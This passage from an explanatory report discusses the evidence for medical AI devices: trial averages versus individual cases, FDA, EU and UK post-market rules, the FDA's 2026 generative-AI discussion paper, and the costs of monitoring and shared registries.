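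The Transpara update was better on average, but it lowered the scores of some cancers. Across both kinds of cancer, 81 mammograms rose to the top score with the new version and 35 fell from it. Of the ten invasive cancers found at screening that lost the top score, six were of the highest grade, which usually grows fastest. Ten cases are too few to establish a pattern, but with the new version, a woman with one of those tumours would have had one radiologist read her mammogram instead of two.

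Good average outcomes can justify a hospital's decision to use a device, but they don't show that the device worked properly in a particular case. Suppose a large trial had shown that the device saves lives, and consider the invented patient whose lung cancer it didn't flag after her hospital raised the threshold. The hospital would have been right to buy the device, but she would still need the record of her own X-ray to find out what went wrong. Similarly, if an alert is correct and the patient dies anyway, the death doesn't show that the decision was bad.

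Averages for smaller groups apply more closely to an individual patient, but a trial can report them only if it recorded which groups its participants belonged to. MASAI had no data on ethnicity, and only 11 of the 31 heart trials reported it. Patients from a group that a trial left out or didn't count have less reason to assume that the trial's average applies to them.

If a good trial has shown that acting on such alerts saves lives on average, a doctor who gets one still has reason enough to examine the patient. What the doctor finds should then count for more than the trial result.

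## Who must produce this evidence, and do the rules ask for enough?

Most of the audits, silent trials and outcome studies described so far were voluntary. Device law in the United States and the European Union requires much less evidence, mainly from manufacturers. It does not require hospitals in either place to measure how accurate a device they have bought is for their own patients.

Much of what people call "the rules" is also not legally binding. Regulators use guidance to describe how makers can satisfy the law, but makers may choose another way. A request for comment or a discussion paper is only a set of questions, though companies read these closely because the answers may become policy.

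### What American law already requires

A company that sells medical devices in the United States must generally run a quality system, which covers how it tests changes and investigates complaints. The current version of this rule took effect in February 2026. Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that it requires a maker to verify a released product again when the design changes. But both generative and ordinary devices can get worse without a design change. The FDA can order a study after sale for certain devices, but makers of cleared software have no general duty to measure its accuracy in use.

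Makers and hospitals must also report incidents, but this depends on someone suspecting that a device was involved. A maker generally has 30 days to tell the FDA that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals, whose duty is narrower, have ten working days to report a death that a device may have contributed to and to tell the maker about a serious injury.

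The American Hospital Association complains that the reporting form sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths and has no place for problems specific to AI. The association suggests adding fields, such as one for a mismatch between the training data and the patients treated. That would make reports more useful, but a hospital could fill in the mismatch field only if the maker had disclosed who was in the training data.

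In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request imposed no new requirements. The agency acknowledged that makers test many of these devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device behaves as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer evaluation, how to balance human review against automated monitoring, and which methods hospitals already use at scale.

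### How the FDA might judge generative devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about devices that generate text or other content. On its web page for the paper, the FDA says that the paper is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

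The paper sorts the functions of a device along two axes. One is how independently the function acts, from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the agency's examples:

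| | Less harm if wrong | More harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice doesn't move a product down the first axis. The FDA would also judge a chatbot on whole, realistic conversations, because a conversation that starts with general information may end with the chatbot telling a patient what to do. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency department would count as harmful, even though it would never miss a heart attack.

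In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepts the two axes but wants them defined more clearly. It warns that two makers could place similar products differently on them, and that sharp boundaries would tempt companies to design around them. It also objects to treating software as riskier simply because a patient uses it. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose today. The FDA is cautious because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer. That applies to both tools, though a mistake by the second matters far more.

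More basically, nobody can yet tell how much evidence a given position on the axes would require. The law firm Covington points this out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and adds that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't connect the axes to the three legal risk classes for devices. The firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

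### Examining a device like a doctor

Nobody can test every question that a user might type, so the FDA is considering an approach borrowed from medical training. Doctors pass exams, practise under supervision and face later checks, without being tested on every possible patient.

For a device, the exam would be benchmarking, a set of reusable tests of the finished product. The maker's instructions, document searches and safety filters all change what the user sees, so a good score for the language model alone wouldn't be enough. The paper lists ten things to test, including whether the device recognises an emergency, admits uncertainty, stays within its intended use under pressure from a user, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers when someone rephrases the question.

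The FDA calls the next stage clinical confirmation. A maker might run the device on old records, run it silently in a hospital, try it on actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its answers to real cases, or carry out a prospective study, though the agency suggests that not every device would need one.

A passing result is harder to define. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the FDA asks whether to compare a device with a reference standard, a panel of clinicians, or clinicians as they perform in practice. It also asks whether the comparison should sometimes be with the care a patient would get without the device, such as a delayed specialist review or no care at all. The choice could decide whether a device passes, because software that drafts X-ray reports might do worse than a rested radiologist but still be better than a month's wait for one.

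The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency" because it thinks the word implies a general, human-like ability. It prefers testing each task the maker claims the device can do and stating where the device is unreliable. This would give hospitals clearer information, but people will also ask a chatbot about things outside its listed tasks, so someone must test how it responds to those questions too. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a separate objection, that the FDA's authority over devices able to do a doctor's work is uncertain.

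### Less certainty before sale, more checking after

The paper's most consequential question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a generative device before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The agency describes three ways to monitor. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change to the underlying model. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. Or the maker could watch for drift, using limits fixed in advance.

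Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers get devices authorised, has campaigned since 2024 for regulators to rely less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of a device on one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring, it says, can catch failures that no earlier study could have predicted.

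Suppose a maker tests its report-drafting software on 300 X-rays and finds no serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate could still be 1%. If the software then drafts 5,000 reports a day across all its customers, that rate would give 50 patients a day a seriously wrong draft. Clinicians who review 50 random drafts a day would find about seven serious errors in two weeks, enough to raise the alarm. By then about 700 patients would have had a seriously wrong draft, though radiologists would have corrected some of them. If clinicians reviewed drafts only once a quarter, the number could reach 4,500.

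Testing 3,000 X-rays before sale would have revealed about 30 serious errors and stopped the launch, and it would have taken no more reading than two months of the daily review. Trading that test for daily review therefore doesn't necessarily save work. It lets the maker pay for the reading later, when it has income, but shifts some of the risk to the first patients. Daily review also continues to check the device after an update, which a test before sale can't do. The trade makes most sense for a device whose errors do little harm or are easy for a clinician to catch, and only if the reviews are frequent and somebody can stop the device quickly.

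Lenz doubts that the FDA will do this. The agency has said in guidance on premarket approval and De Novo review that data collected after a device goes on sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept such data. Lenz also thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out the ideas for monitoring, while the ideas for testing before sale seem to fit its existing powers.

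The trade group AdvaMed had earlier made a narrower argument. After an FDA advisory meeting in 2024, it argued that the agency already had enough power to regulate generative AI devices both before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology wanted the routes to market updated, according to *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025).

### Should the maker or the clinician answer for errors?

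RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. One of the FDA's questions was how to divide monitoring between makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and others (summarised in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)).

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing hospitals and doctors argue that companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices because they are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called more generally for risk-based oversight that leaves room for innovation. Yet makers' instructions typically put responsibility for safety and performance on the professional.

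The providers have the stronger argument about problems inside the product, such as an update that makes it miss small tumours, because a doctor can't inspect the model and may not know that it changed. But in the invented cancer case, the hospital raised the threshold, and the maker might never have heard about it. A fair division of responsibility would make each party answer for what it controls and require each to tell the other about changes.

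### ECRI's reporting network

Investigators may start to receive reports of AI errors by another route. ECRI, an American nonprofit that studies patient safety, has taken confidential reports of device problems since 1972, and in 2026 it began accepting reports about AI too. According to ECRI, its clinicians and engineers investigate every submission, tell the sender what they found, and warn manufacturers, hospitals and regulators of hazards. An investigator who can call the hospital can ask which version of the AI was running, a detail often missing from the FDA's public database.

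AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* describes ECRI's survey of 124 people who manage safety, quality, risk and compliance. Nearly a third had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9%, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected care. The survey suggests that there are errors to report, but it can't show how often AI makes them.

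In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and that Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names. The contract could eventually produce a common method of measurement, but it doesn't oblige any hospital to use one. Schabacker also urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to take it offline.

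### European law asks for more

In the European Union, device makers must look for problems as well as respond to them. Article 83 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a maker to actively and systematically collect data on its device's quality, performance and safety for as long as the device is in use, with effort in proportion to the risk. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) explains that other articles require the maker to report serious incidents, investigate them, and watch for patterns among minor ones. The regulation wasn't written with AI in mind, so it contains nothing specific on drift or model versions.

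The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI devices that an outside body must assess before sale. Makers will have to build in automatic logging and run a monitoring system designed for AI. Hospitals will have to follow the maker's instructions, assign people to oversee the system, watch its outputs, report incidents, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

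These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as their starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly. The second proposal matters more because it could remove the hospital's duties altogether, unless legislators put them into device law.

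Six months is also a short time in medicine. In the invented case of the missed lung cancer, a hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the woman's log a year before anyone wanted to see it.

In a European Society of Radiology survey cited by Cuocolo and colleagues, only 29% of respondents who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and surveillance after sale.

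### Britain and the international draft

Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules for medical devices in June 2025. Makers must have a surveillance plan for each device, collect data on the device in use, and report serious incidents to the MHRA within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. The EU device regulation also places such duties on the maker. The AI Act doesn't apply in Great Britain, so hospitals there have no equivalent duty to keep AI logs.

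The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with makers to resolve regulatory problems on real products. Its findings may shape later rules, but they do not bind anyone outside the programme. The IMDRF's 2026 draft on the life cycle of AI devices would bind makers only if a national regulator adopted it.

### What hospitals do without a legal duty

The 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI is voluntary for American hospitals. But the Joint Commission could make it a condition of accreditation, which would probably change hospitals' behaviour faster than a new federal law.

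Survey data suggest that many hospitals already do some testing. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 national survey and found that, among hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done so. The figures cover predictive models in general, many of which aren't regulated devices. They also don't show how thorough the checks were, since a hospital could answer "yes" after checking 40 scans.

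Here is how the binding rules compare with the five conditions of a governed decision:

| Condition | American device law | EU device law and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Known version | Maker documents design changes; hospital needn't log the version behind each output | AI Act would require automatic logs |
| Authorised use | Maker states the intended use; doctors may depart from it | AI Act would require hospitals to follow the instructions |
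| Current evidence | Mostly complaints and incidents | Maker must collect performance data, but not separately for each hospital |
| Person able to intervene | None required | AI Act would require hospitals to assign oversight |
| Faults acted on | Maker must investigate and report; hospital must report deaths and serious injuries | Maker must investigate, report and look for trends |

Of the conditions, the law best covers acting on faults, but those duties begin only once somebody has found a fault. Current evidence on patients like the one being treated is the hardest to get, and neither system guarantees it. Some software falls outside device law. The American Hospital Association wants clinical decision-support tools to stay exempt from monitoring standards, arguing that hospitals often build them for short-term needs. The exemption is reasonable for a six-month project, but less so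 for a risk score that hundreds of hospitals use for years.

### One side has the patients, the other has the model

Even a willing maker would struggle to produce that evidence alone. It knows how the model works and when it changed, but it usually doesn't learn that a patient whose X-ray was read as normal turned out to have cancer. The hospital can find that out, but the American Hospital Association describes many AI systems as a "black box" whose flaws hospitals have difficulty identifying.

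The FDA has suggested a partial remedy for products built on another company's language model. The model's developer could file information with the agency, such as where the training data came from and how the model fails on medical questions, and product makers could refer to the file in their applications. The file would be confidential, so the hospital still wouldn't see it. Filing would also be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose.

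Cuocolo and colleagues go further in a consensus exercise for the European Society of Radiology, in which 14 experts agreed on 12 recommendations. The panel recommended that makers provide a platform showing performance data from the first day of use, alongside the device's original accuracy and its margin of error. Hospitals would collect data through dedicated staff and partly automated systems instead of relying on volunteers, and could request combined results from all users. The panel came from the society's own committees, so the makers who would have to build the platform had little say in the recommendations.

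Sharing data would save each hospital a lot of work. At hospital B, where 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, auditors would need about 7,000 unselected X-rays to find the 140 cases required for a reasonable estimate of sensitivity. Reading them at a minute each would take about 117 hours. If ten similar hospitals pooled their cases, each would need to read only 700 X-rays, which would take about 12 hours.

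But a shared registry can hide poor performance at one hospital. If the device finds 90% of collapsed lungs at nine of the ten hospitals and only 60% at the tenth, perhaps because of an old scanner, the pooled figure is 87%, which is unlikely to cause concern. The registry would have to report each hospital's results separately. With 14 cases at each hospital, the device would find about 8 at the tenth instead of the expected 12 or 13, enough to justify a closer look. Hospitals may resist such comparisons if patients or lawyers can see them.

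Periodic revalidation, which means repeating the accuracy test on a fixed schedule, is simpler to require and easy to enforce. Cuocolo and colleagues want makers to review their data and present them to users every 6 to 12 months. The American Hospital Association suggests that the FDA require anything from periodic tests to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk. But a fault could go undetected for months between scheduled tests, so revalidation has to be done in addition to monitoring, which adds expense.

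If the law makes manufacturers pay for this evidence, hospitals will probably still bear part of the cost, since the association says that makers often pass on the FDA's application fees through higher prices. That would at least spread the cost across all customers. If each hospital has to pay for its own tests, only rich hospitals will test. Poor ones will use AI untested or go without it, as many rural hospitals already do for lack of staff and money. The association asks for training, technical help and possibly grants.

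An insurer could also make payment depend on evidence. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, already covers some treatments only if the patient takes part in an approved study or registry. It could likewise pay for an AI device only while the hospital supplies results. Small hospitals would find this hardest, and they might lose the payment along with the device. If payment depended on the results, hospitals would also have a reason to make them look good. It would be safer to pay for complete data, whether the results are good or bad, and to include the cost of collecting the data in the price of each scan.
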